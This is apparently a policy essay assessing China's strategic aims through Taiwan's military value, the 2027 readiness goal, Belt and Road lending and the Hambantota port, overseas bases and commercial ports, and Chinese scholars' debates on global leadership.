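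Colby and Grygiel write that China's intention to attack the Philippines "is unknown at this point", and that China claims no Philippine territory beyond islets in the South China Sea. They chose their scenarios by asking what China might be able to do around 2030. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies, Colby said in a talk that the United States should plan for an adversary to pursue its best option even if it is unlikely to do so. That is sensible advice for a defence ministry, but it makes his sequence a planning assumption rather than a finding about what Beijing wants. Responsible Statecraft (2021) objected that he takes China's desire for regional hegemony for granted. Kelley Jhong, the US Army officer who reviewed the book for The Strategy Bridge, thought that China might be content to use means other than force after Taiwan.

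Part of Colby's argument depends more on how China's neighbours would react than on what Beijing plans. In the Washington Examiner's *Elbridge Colby thinks the US military is dramatically unprepared*, he warns that confidence in the United States could collapse if it did not act over Taiwan, and that countries including Japan and Australia might accommodate China. On this view, Beijing could gain primacy without having planned to. Goldstein expects the reverse, because NATO grew and spent more after Russia invaded Ukraine. Much would depend on how the United States had fared, since allies would find it easier to rally round it if its navy had survived.

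### What the island is worth to the PLA

If Taiwan added little to Chinese military power, seizing it would be a poor first step. *Then What?* (Green and Talmadge 2022) makes the most detailed case that it would add a lot, concentrating on submarines and ocean surveillance.

Chinese submarines now leave port in shallow seas and must pass through the island chain's narrow straits, where American sensors can detect them. From bases on Taiwan's east coast they would reach deep water almost at once, so the Americans would sink fewer of them and they would get more chances to attack. China could also lay hydrophones (underwater microphones) on the seabed off that coast to detect distant ships. Green and Talmadge think these would give China a capability it lacks for hitting American ships at long range, and might push Washington into attacking Chinese satellites. In the longer run, quiet nuclear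 submarines based on Taiwan could threaten North-East Asia's shipping lanes and make China's nuclear deterrent harder to destroy. *The Consequences of Conquest* (2022), their shorter version for *Foreign Affairs*, concludes that China's military position "would improve markedly".

Caverley (2025), in *So What?*, answers with a comparison. Jonathan Caverley, who also teaches at the Naval War College, asks how much Taiwan would add to what China can do already. To hit an aircraft carrier, China must find it roughly, fix its position precisely and finish it with a weapon, and the attack fails if any of these steps fails. China already has hundreds of surveillance satellites for the first two steps and hundreds of missiles that can reach far into the Pacific for the last. He gives these ranges, measured from Taiwan's coast:

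| Chinese satellites still working | Taiwan outside Chinese control | Taiwan under Chinese control |
|---|---|---|
| None | Thousands of missiles to 300 km | Thousands to 600 km |
| Some | The same, plus fewer than 10 submarine-launched missiles a week at 1,500 km | Thousands to 600 km, plus fewer than 42 a week at 1,500 km |
| All | Thousands to 700 km, hundreds to 2,700 km | Thousands to 1,000 km, hundreds to 3,000 km |

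The submarine figures come from simple arithmetic based largely on Green and Talmadge's own assumptions. In a week, China's submarines would get about 4.7 chances to attack a carrier, with six missiles each time. American forces would destroy two-thirds of the submarines on the way:

4.7 × 6 × ⅓ ≈ 9 missiles

Bases on Taiwan would raise the number of chances by about half, to 7. If the Americans then detected no submarines at all, the total would be:

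7 × 6 = 42 missiles

Caverley calls the extra 32 or so a rounding error. They would carry about 10 tonnes of explosive over a week, which 18 of China's large land-based missiles could deliver in minutes.

He is also sceptical about the hydrophones because they can detect a ship but cannot locate it precisely enough to hit it. China would still need satellites for that, and if it had plenty of them it would not need the hydrophones. China has not publicly shown that it has the technology, and a Russian maker of a comparable system advertised a range of only 55 km against surface ships, while Green and Talmadge assume more than 1,000 km.

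Caverley is more convincing than Green and Talmadge about present forces. He is less convincing about the distant future, because his study covers current capabilities and their last point is about submarines that China has yet to build in any number. He also concedes that while Taiwan remains outside China's control, the PLA must concentrate on the very hard task of invading it and has fewer forces to spare for coercing Japan and the Philippines. Taking the island would free those forces even if the island itself were worthless.

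Whether China could move on from Taiwan to other targets would depend heavily on how it took the island. Caverley cites a set of war games in which China lost, on average, 90% of its amphibious fleet and 52 other major warships fighting over Taiwan. After such losses, China could not invade Luzon for years, though its shipyards would replace lost ships faster than America's could. If Taiwan gave in to a blockade, China's landing ships would survive and Colby's sequence would be much easier to carry out.

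Beijing's opinion of Taiwan's value matters more for judging its intentions than the island's real value does. Caverley reports that belief in Taiwan's military worth is close to orthodoxy among Chinese strategists, one of whom calls it a "portal" to the Pacific. But many of them also see a separate Taiwan, close to the country's richest coastal regions, as a springboard for attacks on the mainland. The same strategists can want the island both for protection and for access to the Pacific.

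### Ready by 2027, with no plan to invade

Xi has set military goals for the PLA to meet by 2027, its centenary. According to Erickson, the Pentagon reported in December 2025 that Beijing expected its forces to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. In March 2026 the US Intelligence Community judged that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification.

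The US intelligence judgement that China does not plan to attack Taiwan in 2027 and the Pentagon's report that the PLA expects to be able to take the island by then can both be correct, because a military can be capable of an attack that its leaders do not plan. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026), a reprint from the South China Morning Post, described the judgement as an apparent retreat from a Pentagon projection that Beijing *wanted* to take the island by force as early as 2027, but the Pentagon was describing expected capability. The PLA's expectation may also be too optimistic, since generals who have watched Xi purge their colleagues have good reason to tell him that they will meet his target.

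An army that can invade Taiwan is useful to Beijing even if it never invades. It discourages Taipei from declaring independence, makes Washington more cautious about intervening, and backs Beijing's offers of peaceful unification with an obvious threat. Leaders who preferred not to fight would still want the force ready by a fixed date.

The Pentagon considers a landing on Taiwan the most decisive of China's options but also one of the hardest operations the PLA could attempt. A blockade might last for months, and pressure short of war might fail if the Taiwanese endured it. Chinese officials recognise a high risk that an invasion would fail, according to the US Intelligence Community. Xi must also weigh the damage to China's economy, armed forces, social stability and foreign relations, according to the German Marshall Fund (2026). ChinaTalk's *War for Taiwan* argues that even a conquest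 would be a Pyrrhic victory, because trade and financial markets would suffer at once, whether or not the Americans fought, and Chinese troops would then have to hold down a hostile population.

If the PLA had, say, a 70% chance of winning, a general might call it ready, but Xi would face a 30% chance of a defeat that could end his rule. A leader who cares most about staying in power should accept those odds only if waiting looked more dangerous. Greater readiness makes war more likely, but the risk also depends on Taiwan's politics and the likelihood of American intervention, which can change much faster than China can expand its fleet.

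The intelligence judgement could soon be out of date, because it rests on information available by 14 March 2026 and describes current plans, which Xi could change. Trump claimed in August 2025 that Xi had promised not to attack Taiwan while Trump was president, but Beijing has not confirmed this.

### What Beijing would do next

All three readings predict that Beijing wants Taiwan. Leaders worried about survival need it to satisfy nationalists at home and remove a democratic Chinese rival. Leaders seeking primacy want it to break the island chain. Leaders seeking global hegemony could not plausibly leave territory they claim under another power's protection. A seizure would therefore be weak evidence for any one reading over the others.

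Analysts could learn more from the circumstances of an attack. To use invented numbers again, if Taipei formally declared independence, leaders who cared mainly about survival might attack 90% of the time and leaders seeking primacy 95%. The likelihood ratio would be 95/90, or about 1.06, so an attack would barely change the odds that the leaders sought primacy. If nobody in Taipei had moved towards independence, survival-minded leaders might attack only 10% of the time and leaders seeking primacy 25%. The ratio would then be 2.5, so an attack would turn even odds into 5 to 2 in favour of primacy.

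Conduct after a conquest would separate the readings better, but some of the most alarming moves would mean very little:

| Conduct after taking Taiwan | What it would suggest | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles, radars and a large garrison on the island | Almost nothing | Any occupier would prepare for a counterattack |
| Landings on the Senkakus | Little | Beijing already claims them as part of Taiwan |
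| A smaller landing fleet and compromises with neighbours at sea | Regime security | Beijing might be recovering before another move |
| Demands that Japan or the Philippines expel US forces | Regional primacy | Frightened leaders might want the same after a war |
| An official claim to land that Beijing does not claim today | Primacy or more, and strong evidence against fixed aims | Commentators' claims would not count |
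| Forces and threats used to impose rules on states outside Asia | Global hegemony | Some deployments would only protect trade |

AEI's *Toward a Western Pacific Defense Concept* describes a possible "Greater China" that would include Taiwan, the islands of the South China Sea, the Senkakus, parts of India and Nepal, and perhaps Japan's Ryukyu Islands, which include Okinawa. It acknowledges that America's potential partners do not broadly agree that China wants all this, but the list can be used to check whether Beijing makes new claims after taking Taiwan. Beijing already claims the Senkakus and a large area that India governs, so pressing those claims would show persistence rather than new ambitions. It makes no official claim to the Ryukyus, where more than a million people live, and claiming them would seriously weaken the view that its aims are limited.

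Beijing's treatment of Japan after taking Taiwan would help show whether Taiwan was a final claim or a first step. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi described a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan as a threat to Japan's survival. Beijing responded by cancelling flights and cultural exchanges and again banning Japanese seafood. The US Intelligence Community thinks Beijing meant to punish Japan and deter other governments from saying they might get involved in a conflict over Taiwan. That motive would mostly disappear once China held Taiwan. If the pressure on Japan then eased, Taiwan was probably the reason for it. If Beijing instead began demanding that Tokyo give up its American alliance, it would be seeking primacy.

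Before any conquest of Taiwan, governments can look for evidence of wider ambitions in China's purchases of military equipment that an invasion would not require. The Pentagon expects Beijing to seek six aircraft carriers by 2035 in addition to its current three. Taiwan is about 160 km from the mainland, within range of aircraft based there, so leaders who wanted nothing beyond the island would have little need for nine carriers. The carriers could still be meant to guard oil shipments from the Persian Gulf, which would require ports along the way.

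## Belt and Road lending, ports and overseas bases

Chinese companies run many of the ports on the sea route to the Persian Gulf and Europe, and Chinese state banks financed some of them. Xi started the Belt and Road Initiative in 2013 to build and finance railways, power stations, ports and other infrastructure abroad. Critics accuse Beijing of "debt-trap diplomacy", which means lending poor countries more than they can repay in order to take their ports or control their policies. If the accusation is true, the loans are evidence of ambitions far beyond East Asia.

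### From application to default

Jones and Hameiri (2020), in *Debunking the Myth of ‘Debt-trap Diplomacy’*, set out how Chinese projects abroad come about and where the official procedure breaks down:

| Step | What should happen | What often happens |
|---|---|---|
| Application | A foreign government applies to the economic office of the Chinese embassy | A Chinese state-owned builder has lobbied it to apply |
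| Approval | The commerce ministry consults more than 20 other agencies, and the state planning commission must also approve large projects | The agencies coordinate badly and cannot judge the risks well |
| Loan | China Development Bank or the Export-Import Bank of China (Exim Bank) negotiates the terms | The bank has no staff in the country and relies on what the applicant and the builder tell it |
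| Construction | The bank pays the builder directly | The builder wins the contract without competition |
| Supervision | Chinese ministries oversee the builder | They rarely inspect, and their rules are vague |

The builder earns its money whether or not anyone uses the finished railway. The borrowing government guarantees the loan, so the bank also has little reason to ask whether the railway is worth building.

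Jones and Hameiri write that Chinese loans typically cost more than those of traditional development banks. China's Exim Bank agreed to lend 85% of the cost of a railway across Malaysia at 3.25% over 20 years. Its first loan for the port of Hambantota in Sri Lanka charged 6.3% over 15 years.

The contracts are usually secret. AidData, a research lab at the College of William & Mary, collected 100 of them, worth $36.6 billion and signed with 24 countries. *How China Lends*, by Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, compares these with 142 loans that Cameroon had taken from other lenders. Every Chinese contract signed after 2014 contained or referred to a confidentiality clause, and most of these clauses forbade the borrower to reveal the terms. Nearly three-quarters of all the Chinese contracts kept the debt out of the Paris Club, a group of mostly Western governments that renegotiate poorer countries'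 debts together.

Some clauses do more than secure repayment. All eight China Development Bank contracts in the sample let the bank demand immediate repayment if the borrower and China break off diplomatic relations. Beijing does not keep relations with any government that recognises Taipei, so a borrower that recognised Taipei could suddenly owe the whole loan. Four of the eight also count certain actions against the interests of a Chinese "entity" as a default. The sample is small, but the bank uses a standard form, and its other contracts are probably similar.

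The loan contracts contain no overt promise to hand over ports or minerals after a default, according to Devex's *How does China lend*. Chinese lenders prefer cash as collateral. *How China Collateralizes* (Gelpern, Haddad and colleagues, 2025) found that collateral effectively secured almost half of China's lending to public borrowers in developing countries from 2000 to 2021, or about $420 billion. In a typical arrangement, a borrower's state oil company might sell oil to a Chinese state company, which pays into an account at the lending bank in China. The loan might fund something unrelated to oil, such as a road. If the borrower misses a payment, the bank takes the money from the account.

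A lender with such an account has little need to seize a port, but the borrower loses control of part of its income, sometimes for 15 or 20 years. In 14 mostly poor, commodity-exporting countries, these accounts held on average more than 20% of what the government and its state companies had to pay all foreign creditors in a year. Stanford SCCEI's *How China Collateralizes* adds that borrowers must keep refilling the accounts to get new loans.

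If a borrower defaults, a Chinese bank can usually demand immediate repayment of the whole loan, and a default on another lender's loan may be enough to trigger this. Gelpern, Horn and colleagues did not study how often Chinese banks enforce such clauses, and they think some would fail in the courts of a major financial centre. A borrower may still give in to a threat to enforce a clause, even if no court would uphold it. After Sri Lanka stopped paying most of its foreign debts in April 2022, China's Exim Bank eventually rescheduled its loans to the country and did not seize any ports.

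### Hambantota

The debt-trap theory began with Hambantota, on Sri Lanka's southern coast. In 2017 an Indian commentator argued that China had lent Sri Lanka money for a port there, knowing the country could not repay it, and had then taken the port. But in Jones and Hameiri's account, a local politician first suggested a deep harbour in the 1970s, and his son Mahinda Rajapaksa took up the idea as a minister and then as president. A Danish company judged the first phase commercially viable in 2006. Sri Lanka apparently asked India for money as well, but only China agreed.

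China Harbour, a Chinese state-owned builder, pressed Rajapaksa's government to turn a modest plan for a fishing harbour into a huge project, offered free studies and exaggerated the benefits. Sinohydro, another state-owned company, wanted the contract too. According to a former Sri Lankan minister, each company recruited a different brother of the president to argue its case, and in the end they shared the work. This looks much more like two companies competing for a contract than a strategy from Beijing.

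The port opened in time for Rajapaksa's birthday in 2010, with a large rock still blocking the entrance. In 2016 it earned $11.8 million and cost $10 million to run, which left $1.8 million towards loan payments of $67.5 million:

1.8 ÷ 67.5 = 2.7%

The port was a bad investment, but it did not cause Sri Lanka's debt crisis. The $67.5 million was only 3.3% of what the government spent servicing foreign debt that year. Chinese lenders held about 9% of the government's foreign debt, and international bondholders held about 30%. The Chinese share would be higher if the figures included loans to state-owned companies.

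Sri Lanka needed dollars, and it tried and failed to lease Hambantota port to Japanese and Indian companies. In July 2017 it made a deal with China Merchants Port, a Chinese state-owned company. China Merchants paid $973.7 million for 85% of a new company that would run the port under a 99-year lease, and promised to invest another $146.3 million, for a total of about $1.12 billion. Sri Lanka's ports authority still owns the port. The government used the money to build up its reserves and pay other creditors, and it still owed China's Exim Bank for the construction.

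These facts rule out the best-known story, in which Beijing cancelled a debt in exchange for a port. The 99-year lease was also fairly normal, since China Merchants has one of the same length on a port in Newcastle, Australia. But Jones and Hameiri rely partly on statements by Sri Lankan ministers and by an ambassador speaking to Chinese state media, all of whom had reason to avoid embarrassing Beijing. Xi also helped find the investor. Whether or not anyone planned it, a Chinese state bank paid for a port that could not support itself, and a Chinese state company ended up running it.

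Their claim that Chinese navy vessels cannot use Hambantota has become harder to defend since a Chinese military surveillance ship docked there in August 2022. That visit alone does not make the port a naval base, and American and Indian warships have also visited.

### Why Beijing lends

*Chasing China* (Parks, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), AidData's latest count, found that Chinese state institutions committed $2.2 trillion in loans and grants between 2000 and 2023. They lent about $35 for every dollar they gave away. Infrastructure loans to Belt and Road countries made up only 20% of China's overseas lending from 2014 to 2023. In 2023 China committed $141 billion, compared with the World Bank's $92 billion. The share of lending that went to low-income and lower-middle-income countries fell from 88% in 2000 to 24% in 2023.

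One explanation is that Beijing lends to make other countries dependent. Brad Parks and colleagues think it wants to become the lender that "no one can afford to alienate or antagonize", which would help a government seeking global hegemony. But the largest borrower is the United States, with more than $200 billion, and few people think this lets Beijing dictate American policy. Parks also told Egypt Independent that some of the lending to the United States "is really just about the pursuit of profit".

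Jones and Hameiri emphasise China's economic problems at home. After years of heavy construction, most basic industries had 20 to 30% more capacity than they needed, and by 2012 returns on new infrastructure in China had fallen below the cost of borrowing. Chinese banks had plenty of savings to lend, and builders were running out of work. Foreign projects helped both and protected the economic growth that the Party relies on for its authority, so this explanation fits the regime-security reading well.

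They also doubt that China's government is organised well enough to carry out a detailed plan abroad. A researcher at the foreign ministry told them that the ministry had only a "fake role" in the Belt and Road. State companies were told to build nuclear power stations in Romania but did not, because they doubted the stations would be profitable. When Malaysia asked which projects on its territory belonged to the Belt and Road, Beijing could not say.

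RSIS (2020), a school of international studies in Singapore, objects that Jones and Hameiri closely examine only two of the many countries that have signed up to the Belt and Road, Sri Lanka and Malaysia. This is a fair objection to their general conclusions. It does less to defend the debt-trap theory, because they chose the two countries its supporters cited most, and those supporters need better examples if the theory fails there.

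Beijing has tightened its control over overseas lending and changed what it funds. In 2018 Xi called for better projects and more Party oversight. William & Mary (2025) reports that cross-border lending increasingly matches official priorities, including national security. Much of the evidence concerns loans that help Chinese companies buy foreign businesses. After Beijing adopted its "Made in China 2025" plan for technological self-sufficiency in 2015, the share of these loans aimed at sensitive industries such as robotics and quantum computing rose from 46% to 88%.

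The Party can therefore direct money abroad when it cares enough, and fragmentation explains the badly planned railways better than it explains the technology purchases. But the purchases do not show why Beijing wants the technology, since either a government afraid of American export controls or one hoping to overtake the United States would buy robotics companies.

### Whether debt has bought loyalty

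A government that owes China money might support it because it hopes for new loans or fears that China will call in the old ones. This is hard to prove because governments that are already friendly to China also tend to borrow from it. Pakistan, a major borrower, voted with China on Xinjiang in 2022, but it had been China's close partner for decades before the Belt and Road began. Cases in which a borrower's own interests conflict with Beijing's are more informative.

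Many of these borrowers have defied China. Malaysia's new government suspended four projects in 2018 and later revived one of them, a railway, at a lower price. Tanzania cancelled a $10 billion port, and Myanmar cut the cost of another from $7.3 billion to $1.3 billion. Italy left the Belt and Road in 2023, and Panama left in 2025 under heavy American pressure. Not all of these governments were deeply in debt to China, so their defiance is only moderate evidence that debt gives China little leverage.

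Sri Lanka after its default is a better test, because it badly needed Exim Bank to agree to reschedule its loans. When the Chinese surveillance ship was due at Hambantota in 2022, Sri Lanka first put off the visit. David Logan and Robert Watts write in *Debating China’s Use Of Overseas Ports* that it let the ship in a week late, after Beijing intervened. China had enough influence to get that ship into the port, but not enough to prevent a one-year ban on visits by all foreign research ships, which Sri Lanka announced in January 2024 while the debt talks were still unfinished. Sri Lanka imposed the ban largely because India objected to the Chinese ships.

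Trade may be a stronger source of influence than debt. Kardon (2023), in *China's Military Diplomacy and Overseas Security Activities*, points to Germany, where Chancellor Olaf Scholz overrode his cabinet in 2022 to let the Chinese shipping company COSCO buy a stake in a Hamburg terminal. German companies wanted to keep selling to China. A large loan can also hurt the lender. China's state export insurer wrote off $1 billion on the railway between Ethiopia and Djibouti, and the insurer's chief economist called the checks on the project "downright inadequate".

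Debt seems to make it riskier for borrowing countries to oppose Beijing on a few subjects, above all Taiwan, but this influence is far short of global hegemony.

### Patrols and bases

In December 2008 China sent warships to the Gulf of Aden to protect merchant ships from Somali pirates, and it has kept a small task force in the region since. In 2015 some of the ships evacuated several hundred people from the war in Yemen. According to CSIS's *Responding to China's Growing Influence in Ports of the Global South*, 80% of China's imported oil crosses the Indian Ocean, as does 95% of its trade with the Middle East, Africa and Europe. Any government with this much trade at risk would have reason to send a few ships.

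Ships on long patrols need fuel and repairs, and in 2017 China opened its base in Djibouti, at the southern entrance to the Red Sea. The United States, France and Japan also have bases there, and Japan's shows that a country can want one without seeking to dominate the world.

China's second foothold is at Ream, a Cambodian naval base. *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2025) lists the facility's now being operational among the Pentagon's main disclosures. Alaska Veterans Museum describes it as a joint training and logistics centre. Cambodia denies that China has exclusive use of it, and Japanese warships visited in April 2025. Ream is on the Gulf of Thailand, which opens into the South China Sea, so it would help China much more with regional primacy than with operations on other continents.

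The Alaska Veterans Museum page also says that governments and analysts have identified at least 20 other possible sites. American officials have named Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates and Equatorial Guinea, among others. China may not have asked for a base in all of these places, but Kardon expects it to keep trying and to succeed in some cases. The United States has about 750 overseas bases, according to 9DASHLINE's *Investment and technology are driving China’s maritime infrastructure dominance*. Such counts depend heavily on whether small sites are included, but the United States has far more bases than China on any count.

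The small number of Chinese bases is only weak evidence of modest aims. Kardon argues that even an ambitious China would struggle to copy the American network, because it has long land borders with powerful neighbours, its most likely war is over Taiwan, and modern missiles can easily hit fixed bases. Other countries would also react. For example, India might move closer to the United States if China openly turned a Pakistani port into a naval base.

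### What a commercial port can do for a navy

China may need fewer overseas bases because its companies have terminals in so many foreign ports. Kardon and Leutert (2022), in *Pier Competitor*, examined every ocean port outside China and found 96, in 53 countries, where Chinese firms owned or operated at least one terminal. By their count, Chinese warships had visited at least a third of these ports and had undergone significant repairs or maintenance in at least nine. In 2019, for instance, the destroyer *Xi'an* used a dry dock in Alexandria, Egypt, at a terminal mostly owned by Chinese companies. All but 13 of the 96 ports had room for the *Shandong*, then China's largest aircraft carrier. Erickson, who reprints long extracts from the paper in *Must-Read in International Security!*, calls its argument highly compelling.

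In peacetime, such ports can provide warships with fuel, food, water and simple repairs. Their operators also see which ships visit, what they carry and where they are going, and Kardon and Leutert think the PLA almost certainly collects intelligence this way. A 2017 law requires Chinese transport companies to support Chinese forces abroad. But Chinese companies had begun buying ports before Beijing passed some of the main laws on military use, so Kardon and Leutert tentatively conclude that the original motives were largely commercial.

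In a war, Chinese warships would need ammunition, specialist parts, secure communications and missile defences, which a container terminal usually lacks. A country that let them fight from its port would almost certainly be joining the war. An enemy could also close the port by sinking one ship in the entrance channel.

Logan and Watts think Kardon and Leutert still overstate what China can do in peacetime. A port operator cannot admit a foreign warship if the host government refuses, as China found at Hambantota. Half of the 32 Chinese-run ports that had received Chinese warships were in the United States or the territory of its allies. Kardon and Leutert had argued that no single country, or even several, could sharply limit the port network. But Washington might persuade many of these hosts to refuse access together. Logan and Watts also say China has not shown that the ports can give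 its fleet robust support.

The Atlantic Council's *China’s exploitation of overseas ports and bases* warns that China could store weapons in overseas ports in advance, resupply warships there or place missiles near narrow sea passages. This might work for a short time if the host agreed or did not know, and a navy planning for war should prepare for it. But it would be a poor basis for a long campaign, because the host or the US Navy could shut the port once fighting began.

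### The forces each task would need

Protecting Chinese trade and citizens in peacetime takes much less than controlling a distant region:

| Task | Forces and access needed | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Escort merchant ships and evacuate citizens in peacetime | A few warships in rotation, supply ships, friendly ports and transport aircraft | Does this already, but has lacked transport for large evacuations |
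| Keep oil moving in a war with the United States | Many escorts, air cover and defended bases along the Indian Ocean | Far short of this, with one base on the route and ports that hosts could close |
| Dominate a distant region | Large forces stationed there, stocks of ammunition and allies who would let them fight | No treaty allies outside East Asia and no large force based there |

China's current forces abroad fit the peacetime task. Kardon told a US congressional commission in 2023 that the PLA was not prepared for a major war outside East Asia, and that China and the United States were "not competing to be the dominant global security provider". Ream and further port visits have changed little since then. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report, reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Report to Congress on Military and Security Developments* (2025), the PLA's main focus is still the First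 Island Chain. The Pentagon expects China to build forces able to operate worldwide as it grows richer, and cites Beijing's aim of a "world-class" military by 2049. That aim gives little indication of how far from home China intends to fight, because a military can be world-class without 750 bases.

The Pentagon expects China to have nine aircraft carriers by 2035, which would extend its reach. Navies usually need about three carriers to keep one at sea, because the others are in repair or training, so China could keep roughly three at sea. If two stayed near Taiwan and Japan, one would be left for the Indian Ocean. One carrier could impress a small country or cover an evacuation, but it could not defeat the US Navy near the Persian Gulf.

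China's motives will become harder to judge if it tries to protect its oil supply in wartime, because that would require many of the same carriers and defended bases as dominating the Gulf. Neighbours would have good reason to fear these forces whatever Beijing intended. China's motives would be clearer if it built bases far from its trade routes, signed treaties to defend distant governments, or stationed large ground forces in a region where it had few citizens to rescue.

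## What Chinese scholars and the Chinese public say about global leadership

Some Chinese scholars want Beijing to form military alliances, and others think it has already taken on too much abroad. Their articles are much weaker evidence of the leadership's aims than Party texts are. But many of these scholars advise ministries and meet officials regularly, so their arguments give some idea of which ambitions seem normal in Beijing.

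### How free the argument is

Xi insists that the Party leads everything, and the slogan quoted in *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy with Xi Jinping’s Politics in Command* (2025) includes academic life along with the government and the army. In practice, scholars may debate how to reach the Party's goals but not the goals themselves, so no Chinese journal would print a proposal to give up Taiwan. According to Sinification's monthly digest, *Chinese Debates on a Fragmenting Global Order* (2026), Zhang Wenmu of Beihang University said in February 2026 that the chance to take Taiwan was fleeting, while Liu Guoshen of Xiamen University wanted to wait for China's growing strength to draw the island in.

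The limits on what scholars can say publicly also change over time. In March 2022 Hu Wei, a scholar in Shanghai, urged Beijing to break with Vladimir Putin over Ukraine, and censors blocked the website that carried his essay. Sinification's *China's Policy and Intellectual Debates* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Feng Yujun of Peking University publicly called on Beijing to reassess its risky alignment with Russia and to work more with the European Union and Japan.

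Career incentives also shape what scholars say. Yaqi Li (2026), in *What the 2025 U.S. National Security Strategy Reveals*, describes how Chinese experts responded within hours of the strategy's release. They stayed broadly in line with official narratives but competed to sound original, and some had AI write their first drafts. The rewards were online traffic, quotation in official media and invitations to closed-door seminars. Li warns foreigners against treating the loudest commentary as the Chinese view.

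Some scholars reach the leadership through seminars, internal reports and lectures to the Politburo. Wang Huning, once a professor at Fudan University, joined the Politburo Standing Committee in 2017. It is much harder to show that a particular idea changed policy. When a scholar's advice matches a later decision, the scholar may have persuaded the leaders or may only have heard what they were planning.

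### Low profile or achievement

Chinese scholars usually translate Deng's "hide and bide" guidance as "keeping a low profile". *Striving for achievement in a new era* (2020) says the doctrine's second half, about "attaining some achievement", received much less attention. After the 2008 Beijing Olympics, scholars began to argue openly about how much China should try to achieve. In *How Assertive Should a Great Power Be?*, Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University described a growing number of critics who wanted a bolder policy to match China's strength. Defenders of the low profile thought China was still too poor to lead and that boldness would unite other countries against it.

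In October 2013 Xi told officials to "strive for achievement" in relations with China's neighbours. Yan (2014) argued that the new approach worked better than the old one, citing improvements in China's foreign relations since 2012. That assessment was generous, since China quarrelled in those two years with Japan over the Senkakus and with the Philippines over Scarborough Shoal. By 2017, in *China Must Not Overplay its Strategic Hand*, even Yan worried that China might go too far. Qin Yaqing, another leading theorist, thinks the debate is misleading because it presents two opposite strategies, when policy usually combines continuity and change.

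Scholars called for a bolder policy several years before Xi announced one, so they were not simply repeating him. Whether they influenced him is unknown.

### Yan Xuetong's case for leading

Yan has made the best-known Chinese argument for world leadership, in a theory he calls "moral realism". He thinks that a state leads when others follow it willingly, and that they will follow only a state they trust. According to *China's ancient statecraft and the future of the global order* (Kallio 2026), Yan holds that a leader needs a strong economy and strong armed forces as well as good conduct.

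Yan borrows some of his categories from ancient Chinese philosophy. A "humane authority" keeps its word and follows the rules it sets for others. A hegemon is reliable towards its allies but applies a different standard to everyone else. A tyranny depends on force, and an "anemocracy" is erratic. In a June 2025 interview, which Pekingnology translated as *Yan Xuetong on China–U.S. talks, Ukraine, and international order without global leadership*, he said that anemocratic leaders put their personal interests above the nation's, and gave Donald Trump as an example.

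In a 2016 interview republished by the Carnegie Endowment, Yan said China should form military alliances as the United States does, reduce its economic aid and build a more humane society at home. This follows from his theory, since countries have more reason to trust a state that will defend them than one that only lends them money.

Beijing did not take Yan's advice about alliances. Ten years later, *The Desired Global Order from Beijing's Perspective* (Yan and Sun 2026) described the official aim as a world with no military alliances. Yan's independence on this point makes his views more interesting, but it also means that his ambitions for China are not necessarily Xi's.

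Even Yan does not predict global hegemony. In January 2026 he described the present order as bipolar and expected China's rivalry with the United States to continue, which would mean that the United States could still resist Chinese rules. In 2025 he said that some European decision-makers had asked whether Europe and China could lead together, though it was still unclear whether this was feasible.

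### The case for restraint

Wang Jisi of Peking University wants Beijing to calm its relations with Washington. In February 2026 he and the American scholar David Lampton proposed a "new normalisation" in *Foreign Affairs*. It would begin with reassurances over Taiwan, after which the two governments would make large tariff cuts and reopen two consulates they closed in 2020. They cited Deng's reasoning that peace abroad would let China build its strength at home.

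Wang's colleague Jia Qingguo argued in a 2022 article that a state seeking absolute security would take on unbearable costs and end up less safe, and gave the Soviet Union as an example. He welcomes the West's relative decline. In *Global Governance is Shifting from “Western Leadership” to “Multilateral Governance”* (2025), published by iGCU, the Peking University institute he directs, he says this decline creates openings for emerging countries, which should accept more responsibility along with more influence. He describes the result as "multilateral co-governance" rather than Chinese leadership.

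Shi Yinhong of Renmin University has warned since the mid-2010s of "strategic overdraft". He feared that Beijing might not have the strength to keep building up its forces in the western Pacific while financing the Belt and Road across several continents. Pu and Wang, who reviewed the wider Chinese debate, say that overstretch occurs when maintaining the existing system costs more than it brings in. Most of the scholars they studied thought policymakers should give the danger more attention, but they disagreed about how far China was already overstretched.

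These warnings are mixed evidence about the leadership. They show that prominent scholars can oppose expansion in public, but Shi probably would not have warned of overdraft if he had thought Beijing's activity abroad was modest. Zhang Yunling, another senior scholar, argues in Sinification's *China and the World* that China should stop basing its strategies on the assumption that someone could still invade it. If he is right about those strategies, Beijing's planners are more afraid than China's strength justifies, which fits the regime-security reading.

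### All under heaven

The philosopher Zhao Tingyang made *tianxia*, "all under heaven", fashionable again with a 2005 book. He takes his model from the Zhou dynasty, which came to power about 3,000 years ago. In his account, the Zhou were a small people who had defeated a much larger state and could not control its former subjects by force, so they designed a system that others would find worth joining. Zhao wants a world institution built on the same principle. It would belong to no country and would treat the whole world as one political community with no outsiders.

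Someone has to decide what benefits everyone. Critics such as the political scientist William Callahan suspect that China would decide, and that the result would be a new hegemony under an older Chinese name. History supports their suspicion, since the Zhou king was at the centre of the original system and later emperors expected tribute from their neighbours.

*Tianxia* can also mean something much less ambitious. Zheng Yongnian, who heads an institute in Shenzhen, wrote in January 2026 that the Belt and Road followed a "Tianxia" philosophy because it did not try to expel American interests from the countries that joined. Tsang thinks Xi wants to recreate *tianxia* in a stronger sense, but scholars' use of the word is poor evidence for this because they do not agree on what *tianxia* would require.

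### Whether to take America's place

In January 2026 Washington announced that it was leaving dozens of international organisations, and Chinese scholars had to say what they would do with the opportunity. These are some of their answers from the first three months of the year:

| Scholar | What China should do | What it should avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Da Wei, Tsinghua University | Help reform the UN and other existing bodies | Replacing the United States |
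| Jin Canrong, Renmin University | Offer smaller countries security partnerships against American pressure | Open alliances |
| Zhao Hai, Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | Defend the UN and international law more actively | Strict non-interference |
| Zheng Yongnian, Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen | Inherit the Western-led order and keep trade open | Setting up a separate bloc |
| Ding Yifan, Jin Canrong and Di Dongsheng, in a joint discussion | Build a system in which countries with trade surpluses and deficits both adjust | Simply taking over America's role |

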